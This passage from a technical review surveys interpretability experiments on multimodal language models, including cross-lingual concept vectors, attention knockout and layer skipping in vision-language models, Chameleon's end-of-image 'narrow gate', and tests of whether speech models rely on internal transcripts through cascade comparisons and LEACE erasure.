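The model translated the concept better when the vector inserted into the French-to-Chinese prompt was averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs than when it came from a single source language. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average should have been a blend that the model could not use well. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement came from combining languages. The pattern also appeared in other models, including Llama-3 and the multilingual Aya-23.

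Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the models' internal space is centred on English. They had four larger models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared inside the model first. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71 percent of words in Gemma-2-27B but only 41 percent in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on many more languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as articles and prepositions seldom did in Aya and Llama.

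Since the logit lens tends to favour English, Schut and colleagues' steering experiment is stronger evidence. They built vectors for 72 target words from sentences in each of five languages, then used them to try to make the models write the target word in a given language. English vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They reason that vectors from all languages should work equally well in a language-neutral space.

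Neither argument settles the question. Dumas and colleagues show that concepts are not tied to the language of the input, but an English-centred model could pass their test too. If such a model turned German, Dutch and Russian words into the same English-like state, the average of those states would still be English-like and usable. They also tested only simple words that are easy to translate, not words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no English equivalent.

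The steering result could also arise because a model trained mostly on English may compute less noisy states for English sentences. English vectors would then contain less noise even if the concept itself belonged to no language. The improvement from averaging in Dumas and colleagues' experiment suggests that vectors from single languages contain such noise. Wu and colleagues' sentiment results do not show an advantage for English either, since in six of the eight comparisons in their table, words in the language of the text moved the sentiment further in the intended direction than English words did.

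Schut and colleagues suggest the studies may also measure different things. A model might encode a concept in several ways but use only some of them when it writes, and translating a single word is a different task from writing a sentence.

A direct test would compare the English vector for a concept with the average of its vectors in several other languages, scaled to the same length. An advantage for English would then be harder to explain as noise. The same test could be run on images and sound, where Wu and colleagues inserted only English words. If the Chinese word for "green", or an average over many languages, changed Chameleon's answer as reliably as "green" does, the intervention would not depend on the word being English.

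## Cutting the path from image to text

To find which states and connections a model needs in normal use, researchers remove part of the computation and measure what the model can no longer do. Inserting a word vector can change what a model outputs about an image, but it does not show this dependence. The removal experiments suggest that adapted models depend on the middle layers and on many image positions at once. In at least one native model, most of the information about an image passes through a single position.

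### Three tools on one prompt

Suppose a model receives a picture of a red square followed by the question "What colour?". The sequence consists of image positions, then question positions, then the last position, where the model produces its answer. Information about the picture can reach the last position in two ways:

- Direct route: image positions → last position
- Route through the question: image positions → question positions → last position

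Information moves between positions through attention. In each layer, a position computes a score for every position it may draw on. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the position receives a weighted average of the information from those positions.

Attention knockout sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity, so their weights become 0 and the other weights grow so that the total is still 1. Suppose the last position gives a weight of 0.5 to the image, 0.3 to the question and 0.2 to itself. Blocking its attention to the image raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The hidden states at the image positions stay the same, and the question positions can still attend to them.

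Layer skipping leaves out the computation at the image positions for a range of layers. To skip layers 3 to 7, a researcher replaces the image states after layer 7 with those from after layer 2, while the text positions go through every layer as usual. The version described below also blocks text positions from attending to the image in the skipped layers.

With activation patching, the third tool, a researcher can copy the states at the question positions from a run on a green square into the run on the red one. One way to score the result is:

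restoration = (P(green) after patching − P(green) before) / (P(green) in the green run − P(green) before)

If patching raises the probability of "green" from 0.02 to 0.50, and the green run gives 0.98, the restoration is 0.48 / 0.96 = 0.5.

The tools support different conclusions:

| Tool | If the original answer suffers | If little changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention knockout | The model cannot fully make up for the loss of these connections | The model can do without them, but may normally use them |
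| Layer skipping | The model needs these layers to process the image states or to pass them to the text | Image states that miss these layers work about as well |
| Activation patching | The copied states carry information that can decide the answer | The copied states lack the information, or other states outweigh them |

None of these results shows that visual information becomes word-like when it travels through the positions of the question's words. Those positions can hold visual information in directions that no word uses.

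### Routes that replace each other

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, applied knockout and patching to the same tasks and got seemingly contradictory results. They mainly used Qwen3-VL-4B, an adapted model, and built pairs of pictures that call for different answers to the same question. In the patching test, they replaced the states at the question positions in every layer with states from the other picture, so that the question positions and the image positions supported different answers. The table shows results for natural photographs:

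| Task | Answers that followed the patched question positions | Accuracy change, last position cut off from image | Accuracy change, question cut off from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Locating an object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

When the model named an object, its answer almost always followed the image positions, which suggests it used the direct route. Yet blocking that route did no harm. Salazar and colleagues explain this with a third test, in which they gave the model random noise instead of a picture and copied in the question states from a run with the real picture. The model named the object correctly in 81.9 percent of cases. The question positions therefore also held the object's identity, and the model could use them when the direct route was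 blocked.

A knockout that causes no drop is therefore weak evidence that a connection is unused. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) likewise treats knockout as a measure of how sensitive the model is to losing access to the image, not of how often it uses that access. The patching test is also limited, because it shows which of two conflicting sources prevails, and the other source may still contribute when the two agree.

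The route also depends on the prompt. When the instructions listed the possible answers, object naming shifted towards the question positions, although accuracy barely changed. Comparisons between models should therefore use the same prompt format.

### Where adapted models need the image

In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) used layer skipping and knockout to find the layers that matter. They tested six adapted models on 2,000 questions from each of six benchmarks, and scaled the results so that 1 is the unmodified model's score and 0 is its score without any image information.

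Skipping the first six layers at the image positions left performance above 90 percent in every model. Performance fell to the no-image level only when about half of the network was skipped. When five layers were skipped at a time, starting at different depths, the damage peaked around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B (OneVision-4B below) and layer 12 in InternVL2-8B. Skipping layers at the very beginning or end had little effect.

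On text-only tasks, by contrast, performance collapsed after skipping just a few early layers. Palacios and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble pieces of words into concepts, and that image states do not need this step. This agrees with the finding that early image states resemble text states from the middle layers. However, the comparison is not quite fair. In the image test, the question went through every layer, but a text-only prompt has no image positions, so skipping layers also disrupts the question. A closer match would be to replace the picture with a caption and skip early layers only at the caption's positions.

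Using both tools also helps separate processing the image from passing it to the text. In OneVision-4B, blocking attention from text to image in layers 6 to 12 did no harm, but skipping the same layers at the image positions did. The model was evidently still processing the image in those layers, before the text positions used it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, both interventions did harm at the same depth.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, report a result that seems to conflict with this one on the role of early layers. They took the vector for a concept such as "Jupiter" from the text side of an adapted model and optimised an image until its representation matched that vector. This worked from the first layer for a variety of concepts. The two results may still be compatible, because alignment in a layer does not mean that the model needs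 that layer. If image states already correspond to text when they enter the backbone, the model loses little by skipping the first few layers.

Palacios and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to answer multiple-choice questions from the hidden state at the last position. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the classifier was about as accurate as the full model by layer 14, while the logit lens reached that accuracy only in later layers. The middle layers had therefore largely determined the answer before it was readable as an output word.

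### Measuring which modality holds more

To compare how a model represents pictures and text, Palacios and colleagues used information imbalance, which tests how well nearest neighbours in one set of vectors predict neighbours in another. For each item, the researcher finds its nearest neighbour among the image states, then looks up that neighbour's rank among the text states, where rank 1 is the closest. With N items, the imbalance from images to text is:

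imbalance(image → text) = (2 / N²) × sum of the N ranks

For a large collection, the value is close to 0 when the neighbours match and about 1 when the two sets are unrelated. Unlike neighbour overlap or CKA, it can differ depending on the direction of comparison.

In an invented example, the image states lie along a line, with a toy dog at 0, a dog at 1, a wolf at 3 and a cat at 7. The text states also lie along a line, with the toy dog at 0, the dog at 10, the wolf at 11 and the cat at 13. The toy dog is next to the dog in the image states but far from all the real animals in the text states.

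| Item | Nearest image | Its rank in text | Nearest text | Its rank in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy dog | dog | 1 | dog | 1 |
| Dog | toy dog | 3 | wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | dog | 1 | dog | 1 |
| Cat | wolf | 1 | wolf | 1 |

The imbalance from images to text is 2/16 × 6 = 0.75, and from text to images it is 2/16 × 5 = 0.625. With only four items, a perfect match would score 0.5 and random neighbours would average 1. Text predicts image neighbours better than images predict text neighbours, because text contains a distinction that is nearly lost in the image states.

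Palacios and colleagues paired questions about pictures with the same questions about captions. They compared the hidden states at the last position for each pair, before and after visual instruction tuning, the stage that trains the backbone itself on questions and instructions about images. Tuning brought the two versions much closer together in the middle layers, roughly layers 6 to 13 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 16 to 22 in OneVision-4B. In later layers, text states predicted image states better than the reverse, most clearly in OneVision-4B. Palacios and colleagues take this to mean that text, which the backbone learned first, remains the more informative modality.

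Both versions of a prompt end with the same question, which could by itself make their last states similar. A comparison at the image and caption positions avoids this problem. The table gives the imbalance for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over both directions:

| Layers compared | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Early (1–5) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Middle (6–17) | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Late (18–32) | 0.13 | 0.14 |

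At these positions, tuning brought images and text closer together, most of all in the middle layers, but they matched best in the late layers both before and after tuning. The late layers' value was low even before tuning, when only the connector had learned from images, so a backbone trained on text alone was already arranging image states much as it arranged captions.

### Training only the middle layers

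If the middle layers do most of the work of combining images with text, training them alone should be nearly enough. Palacios and colleagues repeated the instruction tuning of two models, updating either the middle layers or all the others, and compared the results with full fine-tuning:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | OneVision-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layers | 6–16 | 8–25 |
| Performance, only middle layers trained | 98.9% | 100.4% |
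| Performance, only other layers trained | 93.7% | 98.0% |

The number of trainable layers does not explain the middle group's advantage, because the middle group had 11 layers and the other group 21 in LLaVA, and both groups had 18 in OneVision-4B. Training only the middle layers also took 14 percent less time in LLaVA and 24 percent less in OneVision-4B. The advantage tended to be larger on benchmarks where models do badly without the image.

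This shows that changing the middle layers is enough to learn the tasks. The other layers may still be needed, since they kept running with their earlier weights. Training the outer layers also worked fairly well, especially in OneVision-4B. That model's standard recipe includes full training on 85 million image–text pairs before instruction tuning, so much of the integration may already have been in place.

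The contrast is sharper in Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which uses extra layers to bring image features into the language model rather than putting image tokens into the text sequence. The language model's own weights don't change during multimodal training. When Palacios and colleagues left only the extra layers between layers 10 and 65 active, performance was 103.5 percent of the full model's. With only the remaining extra layers active, it was 39.5 percent.

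There is strong evidence that adapted models combine images with text in the middle layers. This makes the semantic hub hypothesis more plausible, because a language model forms its most abstract text states in those layers. But the experiments do not isolate the word-like part of those states, so they do not test the dependence claim.

### Video and sound

Information from videos seems to follow a similar route. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong et al., 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on 4,800 pairs of Italian sentences about 100 videos. One sentence in each pair was true, and the other differed in a small but important detail, such as whether a girl is upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. The prompt contained both sentences as options, and the researchers measured which one the model assigned a higher probability as a response.

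They blocked different parts of the text from attending to the video in all layers. For the pairs about causes, Qwen2.5-VL was right 81 percent of the time with the video and 62 percent without it. Blocking the whole user prompt removed 15.5 points of that 19-point gain, even though the response could still attend to the video directly. Blocking the response instead changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points in either model on any type of question. On pairs about causes and spatial relations, most of the drop came from blocking the two options, while blocking the instruction to choose between them lowered accuracy by less than one point.

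So the models mostly used the video while processing the sentences they had to judge. Within those sentences, nouns were consistently among the words for which blocking access to the video had the largest effect. Blocking the response's access had only a small effect, but this is less conclusive because Salazar and colleagues showed that a model can use another route when the direct one it normally uses is blocked.

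The results on the order of events are hard to interpret. Both models scored below chance on these pairs, at 43 and 44 percent. Much of the problem seems to come from the wording. On the 523 pairs whose true sentence used "while", Qwen2.5-VL scored 13 percent and LLaVA-OneVision 17 percent. Without the video, they scored 12 and 25 percent, so the video hardly helped Qwen2.5-VL and made LLaVA-OneVision worse. When the models could answer with the letter A or B, accuracy on the questions about order rose to 77 and 73 percent.

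*From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports the same route for sound and video together in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Blocking the question's access to both in the middle layers caused large drops, while blocking the last position's access to them caused almost none.

### One token in Chameleon

The models discussed so far all started from a language backbone. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on images and text and can generate both. The released versions of Emu3 specialise in either understanding or generating images, so the researchers fine-tuned the generating version to do both.

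The researchers first measured the modality gap, the separation of image and text vectors into different regions of one space. In Chameleon, the typical cosine similarity between image and text states stayed below 0.10 in every layer, so the two were nearly perpendicular. With depth, the similarity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and fell from about 0.2 to 0 in Emu3. When they grouped similar states into clusters, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only one modality, while clusters in the late layers of LLaVA-OneVision often contained both.

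Chameleon nevertheless passed Wu and colleagues' similarity test, which shows that a real model can satisfy the matching inequality while its image states stay far from its text states.

In all of these models, a special end-of-image token marks the point where the picture ends and the text begins. Serra and colleagues blocked the text positions from attending either to this one token or to all the image positions before it. The table shows scores for captions of COCO photographs and for questions about images:

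| Model and task | No blocking | End-of-image token blocked | All image positions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In Chameleon, losing the one token that follows the image did more damage than losing all the image positions. Because it comes after every patch, this token can collect information from all of them before any text draws on it. Serra and colleagues call it a narrow gate. In LLaVA-OneVision, losing the same token made almost no difference. The same was true of Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U, which are also built on pretrained language models.

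Emu3 depends less on the token than Chameleon does. Blocking Emu3's image positions hurt its answers to questions more than blocking the token did. In Chameleon, some image information also reaches the text by other routes. Blocking only the last image position before the token lowered its caption score from 0.48 to 0.32, a drop that Serra and colleagues do not treat as important.

Activation patching supports the same conclusion. The researchers used pictures of two kinds of animal, copied the end-of-image state from one run into the other at a single layer, and asked the model what the animal was. At the best layers, the animal from the copied state became more probable than the original in about 90 percent of cases in Chameleon and 75 percent in Emu3. In LLaVA-OneVision, the patch had no measurable effect. The copied state came from a real image, so this intervention is closer to normal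 use than inserting a word vector.

Fine-tuning can make the models much less dependent on the end-of-image token. Serra and colleagues fine-tuned Chameleon and Emu3 on 15,000 examples while blocking attention from the text to this token. Afterwards, the models did almost as well without the token as with it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not have this effect. The image information was evidently available at other positions, and the models could learn to use it there.

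### Why colour words still work

These results make it unclear why one of the earlier interventions worked. Wu and colleagues changed the colours named in Chameleon's answers by writing word vectors into its image positions. But Chameleon's own image states are hardly word-like, and most of the information about a picture reaches the text from a different position.

A likely explanation is that Chameleon can use a word vector at an image position even though it does not normally write one there. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so an attention head that has learned to pick up "green" from a text position can probably pick up the same vector from an image position. This ability could come entirely from processing text and would exist even if no real image ever produced a word-like state.

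The inserted word could then affect the answer through the end-of-image token or directly from the image positions to the text positions. Blocking all image positions lowered Chameleon's scores on questions and captions, so the model normally makes some direct use of them. Wu and colleagues kept the word in place from a chosen layer onward, so its information could travel by either route at many layers.

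This explanation is an inference from the two papers, and neither tested it. A combined experiment could test it by inserting "green" at the image positions and blocking the text's access to either the end-of-image token or the image positions. If the insertion changes the answer only when the text can access the end-of-image token, the word passes through that token. A second experiment could apply the logit lens to the end-of-image token's state after an ordinary green picture, to check whether a word-like state forms there without the insertion.

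### From text to images

Serra and colleagues tested only the path from images to text. The path from text to images matters for models that generate images. A study of invented words found a similar difference between accepting word states and accepting image states.

In *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired images of unfamiliar 3D objects with made-up names such as "brindolt". They tested whether a model could draw such an object if its name had the right hidden state. They ran pictures of the object through the model, averaged the hidden states at the image positions, and rotated the name's hidden state towards this average at one layer. They then asked the model to draw "a photo of a brindolt". A separate image encoder checked whether the drawing resembled the right object more than it resembled any of 11 others, or 23 others for the first model in the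 table.

As a control, they turned the name towards the state of a real word, such as "elephant", and checked whether the model drew an elephant. The table shows the share of correct drawings at the best layer:

| Model | No change | State from images | State from a real word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL-7B | 0.036 | 0.584 | not reported |
| Janus-Pro-1B | 0.052 | 0.583 | 0.625 |
| Lumina-DiMOO-8B | 0.104 | 0.167 | 0.656 |
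| Omni-Diffusion-7B | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

In the last two models, states from words could control the drawing, but states from images could not. Both models take in images through a codebook, a fixed list of visual patterns that serve as image tokens. A decoder can rebuild the picture from these tokens. A codebook entry describes what a patch looks like, not which object it belongs to. BAGEL and Janus-Pro instead use encoders that already represent what a picture shows. Qiu and colleagues conclude that sharing weights is not enough and that the two directions need a common semantic format.

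Chameleon also uses a codebook, and it also accepts word vectors while keeping its image states in a different format. The parallel is only suggestive because Qiu and colleagues did not test Chameleon and edited states at text positions. Their comparison also uses four models that differ in many other ways.

Depth also matters, because similar states help only if they arise early enough for the rest of the computation to use them. In BAGEL, which has 28 layers, the edit worked best at layer 7 and had no effect from layer 14 onward. In a related test on one group of objects, training the model to match names with images just before the output made the match perfect, but the share of correct drawings fell from 0.562 to 0.492.

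Knowledge can also transfer partially between naming and drawing. When BAGEL learned an object only by naming pictures of it, it drew the object correctly 36 percent of the time. When it learned an object only by drawing it, it chose the correct name from four options 52 percent of the time, up from 24 percent before training. But when tested on one group of objects, it was no better than an untrained model at producing the name without options, so a multiple-choice test alone would have overestimated what it had learned.

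*On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* (2026) finds that models generating images one token at a time depend on the image tokens at every layer, because each new token builds on the earlier ones. Layers that are dispensable for answering questions may therefore still be needed for generating images.

### Vision in text-only reasoning

If language organises everything inside a model, learning from images should leave its reasoning about text mostly unchanged. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found evidence against this. They subtracted the average image vector from the average text vector, scaled the result to length 1, and called this direction v. They then removed the part of each hidden state h that lies along v while the model answered questions without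 any image:

new h = h − (h · v) × v

For example, if h is (3, 2) and v is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 2).

In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a navigation task, which describes a walk in words and asks whether it ends where it began. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In LLaMA-7B, a similar model trained only on text, removing the same direction lowered accuracy on the navigation task by 2 points.

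Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chameleon uses something it learned from images when it reasons about space in text. If so, the direction that separates the modalities contributes to the model's reasoning as well as marking the type of input. The comparison with LLaMA is imperfect because Chameleon is not built on LLaMA and was trained on different text. A direction computed from Chameleon's vectors may simply be less meaningful in another model.

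The result was less clear in adapted models. The text-only Qwen models already showed a selective effect of 18.5 to about 34 points, and multimodal training strengthened it. This suggests that adaptation extended a structure learned from text. In Chameleon-30B, the standard direction had no selective effect, and the researchers found one only after computing the direction differently. Vision may therefore influence text reasoning in native models, but the size of the effect depends on the model and the method.

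### Whether the training history is the cause

The available comparisons do not establish whether starting from a language model makes a multimodal model depend on language, or whether training from scratch avoids this. Serra and colleagues propose three possible reasons for the narrow gate: learning to generate images as well as text, training from scratch, and an image encoder that captures appearance more than meaning. Chameleon and Emu3 have all three, so they do not show the effect of training from scratch alone.

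Learning to generate images is not enough to produce a narrow gate, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images and do not have one. But both models combine a pretrained language backbone with an encoder that captures meaning, and either the backbone or the encoder could explain why they differ from Chameleon.

The drawing experiment hints that the encoder matters. BAGEL and Omni-Diffusion both descend from Qwen2.5 language models, but only BAGEL could use states from images. A text-trained backbone was evidently not enough to put images into a format the rest of the model could use as a concept.

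In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared three adapted models with SOLO, EVE and SAIL. They call the latter three native because they learn to process images within one shared system, whether or not they were trained from scratch. Image states changed earlier in the native models than in the adapted ones, whose image states stayed close to the encoder's output through the first layers. This could mean that the backbone has to do early visual work when no pretrained encoder has done it. Zhu and Wu acknowledge that the training methods differ too much for a controlled comparison.

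A controlled test would train four models on the same data, one for each combination of backbone (pretrained or new) and encoder (capturing meaning or appearance). Even if these models used different routes, that would not show that they depend on language to different degrees, because information in any format can pass through one position or many. Chameleon's end-of-image token is a convenient place to test the format directly. A researcher could remove the part of its state that the logit lens decodes as the animal's name, leave the rest intact, and check whether the model still names the animal.

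## Testing whether a speech model depends on an internal transcript

Speech allows a more precise test of the dependence claim than images do, because a recorded sentence has a transcript, so researchers know in advance which words the model might be using. A photograph has no single correct description, and for SALMONN's animal sounds, Wu and colleagues had to choose a word to insert. With speech, researchers can look for the transcript's words in the hidden states, remove them, and check whether the model still answers correctly.

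Researchers can also compare the speech model with a pipeline, or cascade, which certainly depends on a transcript. In a pipeline, a speech recogniser turns the recording into text and a language model answers from the text alone, so it cannot use anything the transcript leaves out. A speech model that relies on an internal transcript should behave much like a pipeline.

### The cascade equivalence hypothesis

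Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, turned this expectation into a testable claim about tasks where the transcript is enough. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right answer. The condition is:

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the audio adds about the answer once the transcript is known. The audio adds almost nothing about the topic of a news report, but it can add a lot about sarcasm. Suppose half the people who say "Great, another meeting" are sincere, and their tone always reveals which ones. The transcript then gives 0 bits of information about sincerity, and the audio gives 1 bit. Billa calls this difference the acoustic surplus.

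The hypothesis is that when the surplus is close to zero, a speech model and a pipeline with the same language model should give the same answer to each question, including the wrong ones. They should agree less when the surplus is large, if the speech model uses the extra information.

The prediction does not strictly follow from the condition, because the condition concerns recordings and their correct answers, not how a model works. A speaker's accent could mislead a speech model even when the words alone determine the correct answer, and the model's errors would then differ from the pipeline's. A model could also match the pipeline's answers without an internal transcript, by representing a sentence's meaning in a form that is not word-like. The behavioural comparison therefore needs supporting evidence from the model's internal representations.

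### Why the language models must match

Billa tested three open models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal) and the closed Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each open model, Billa built a pipeline from the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model underlying the speech model, such as Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox. If the pipeline used a different language model, its disagreements with Ultravox could come from the sound or from differences in how the two language models reason.

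Cohen's kappa measures how often two systems give the same answer, corrected for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With four equally common topics, two systems that guess at random agree 25 percent of the time. If the two systems being compared agree on 95 percent of the items, kappa is (0.95 - 0.25) / (1 - 0.25), or about 0.93. On commonsense questions, Ultravox had a kappa of 0.65 with a pipeline built on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.78 with the matched pipeline, so part of the apparent difference between Ultravox and the Qwen pipeline came from the language model.

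The other measure, the overlap of wrong answers, is how often two systems choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four topics there are three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time. This baseline is too low in practice because some mistakes are more common than others. For example, Ultravox and its pipeline both classified a story about Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of science and technology, and an unrelated model might well do the same. Mismatched pipelines provide a better baseline, and their overlap was consistently lower than that of matched pipelines.

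### How closely the models follow their pipelines

The table shows kappa between each speech model and its matched pipeline:

| Task | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 0.55 | 0.05 |

For comparison, two pipelines that differed only in the size of their Whisper model agreed with a kappa of 0.93 to 0.98 on the tasks where the transcript is enough. On news topics, Ultravox is therefore almost as close to its pipeline as one pipeline is to another. When Ultravox and its pipeline were both wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. In 81 percent of these joint errors, both had the words right, so the mistake came from the language model's reasoning.

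Qwen2-Audio diverges more, even on sentiment. This may be because it uses sound differently, as Billa suggests. But if training on audio changed the weights of its language model, the "matched" pipeline contains a slightly different language model, which could explain some of the divergence.

Agreement fell on emotion and sarcasm, as the hypothesis predicts for models that use tone. But if the models used tone well, they should also have been more accurate than the pipeline. On emotion, Billa's strongest pipeline scored 51.8 percent without access to tone, compared with 39.8 for Ultravox and 43.6 for Qwen2-Audio. On sarcasm, Qwen2-Audio scored 52.8 percent on a two-way choice, so its near-zero kappa mostly reflects near-random answers. Gemini scored 68.1 percent on sarcasm against the pipeline's 60.0, but its language model is unknown and it has no matched pipeline.

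Noise hurt the speech models more than it hurt the strongest pipeline. With background voices as loud as the speaker, the pipeline lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points on tasks where the transcript is enough, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and commonsense questions. On sentiment, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead to 5.6 points behind.

This result does not hold for all speech models. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) compared the newer Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with an approximately matched Whisper pipeline on spoken Korean questions. The speech model did better at every noise level, and its lead was largest under severe noise. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. In a noisy recording, Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", which misled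 the language model that received the transcript, while a speech model could often recover the intended command. In the same study, however, a speech model replaced "rap" with "rock", a detail that a correct transcript would have preserved.

Billa's recordings for news, sentiment and commonsense questions were also synthetic, which may make the recogniser seem more accurate than it would be on natural speech. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), a pipeline's accuracy on facts stated in the recording fell from 100 to 72.3 percent on natural speech, where the recogniser transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario".

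### Looking for the transcript in the hidden states

Billa examined Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio from the inside, starting with probes, simple classifiers trained to recover a property from the hidden states. One probe tried to spell out the transcript, and its score is roughly the share of characters it got right:

| Layer | Ultravox | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
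| 24 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| 31 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

In Qwen2-Audio, the text is already partly readable when the sound enters the language model, while in Ultravox it becomes readable gradually. A low probe score does not prove that the text is absent, because the same probe reached only 0.26 in the last encoder layer of Whisper, a model built to transcribe speech.

Other probes recovered loudness well in every layer, but pitch less well. In Qwen2-Audio, the pitch probe explained 63 percent of the variation in pitch at layer 0 and 48 percent at layer 31. The models therefore retain some information about the sound alongside the text.

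The logit lens showed transcript words directly. In Ultravox, 34 percent of the tokens the lens returned at layer 31 appeared in the true transcript, up from about 1 percent at layer 16. For a sentence containing "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", it returned "the House of Commons in July". In Qwen2-Audio, the share peaked at 23 percent, and the output included fragments in several languages. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Billa applied the lens only to audio positions in Ultravox but to all positions in Qwen2-Audio.

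The lens also finds the words very late, at layer 31 of the 32 in Ultravox's language model, so other positions have at most one layer left in which to use them. The words may be a by-product of predicting the next word at each audio position, and the answer may rely on earlier states that the lens decodes poorly.

Billa tested whether the visible text could account for the answers by giving it to a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares this "implicit cascade" with Ultravox itself:

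| Task | Kappa with Ultravox | Accuracy from the visible text | Ultravox's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.94 | 88.1% | 86.7% |
| Sentiment | 0.14 | 51.3% | 84.2% |
| Commonsense | 0.25 | 33.1% | 66.9% |
| Emotion | 0.15 | 22.4% | 42.1% |

A few keywords such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to identify a topic, but sentiment can depend on a single "not". The visible text was almost useless for identifying sentiment, yet Ultravox answered well, so it must have used information that the lens did not show at layer 31. That information could still be a more accurate transcript in directions the lens cannot decode, so the experiment does not establish whether it was word-like.

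### Erasing the words with LEACE

To test whether the models need the text, Billa removed it with LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, designed the method to make a concept undetectable to any linear classifier while changing the hidden states as little as possible. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. LEACE achieves this in four steps:

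1. Collect hidden states with a label for the concept, such as which word the speaker said, and subtract their average.
2. Whiten the states, which means rescaling and mixing their dimensions until they vary equally in every direction.
3. Find the directions that correlate with the labels, and take each state's component along them.
4. Undo the whitening for that component and subtract it from the original state.

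As a formula:

new x = x − W⁺ P W (x − average)

W is the whitening step, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening.

A small invented example shows why the method needs all of this. The states below have two numbers, and the recordings differ in both the word and the speaker's pitch:

| Recording | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog", high pitch | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
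| "Dog", low pitch | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| "Cat", high pitch | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |
| "Cat", low pitch | (−2, −1) | (−1, 0) |

The second number indicates the word, but setting it to 0 is not enough, because the first number would still average 1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and a classifier could use that difference. LEACE here subtracts the second number from both, so the two words have identical states and the pitch remains readable.

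Billa fitted several erasers. The main "text" eraser removed 159 dimensions that predict the first word of the recording. Two others removed the dimensions that predict the character at each moment (49) or the overall counts of each letter (48). As controls, Billa removed 159 random dimensions, and two that predict pitch and loudness. Each eraser acted on nine layers at once. The table shows accuracy in percent, with Ultravox first and Qwen2-Audio second:

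| Erased | News topics | Sentiment | Commonsense | Emotion | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.9 / 80.6 | 86.1 / 83.0 | 70.4 / 63.6 | 40.8 / 43.5 | 57.2 / 52.8 |
| First word | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Characters over time | 9.0 / 0.0 | 63.8 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 / 0.0 | 32.5 / 4.1 |
| Letter counts | 5.9 / 20.1 | 19.4 / 35.5 | 19.6 / 6.5 | 3.1 / 4.1 | 34.5 / 15.5 |
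| Pitch and loudness | 70.0 / 75.1 | 70.4 / 79.1 | 50.8 / 57.1 | 37.7 / 25.5 | 53.2 / 50.0 |
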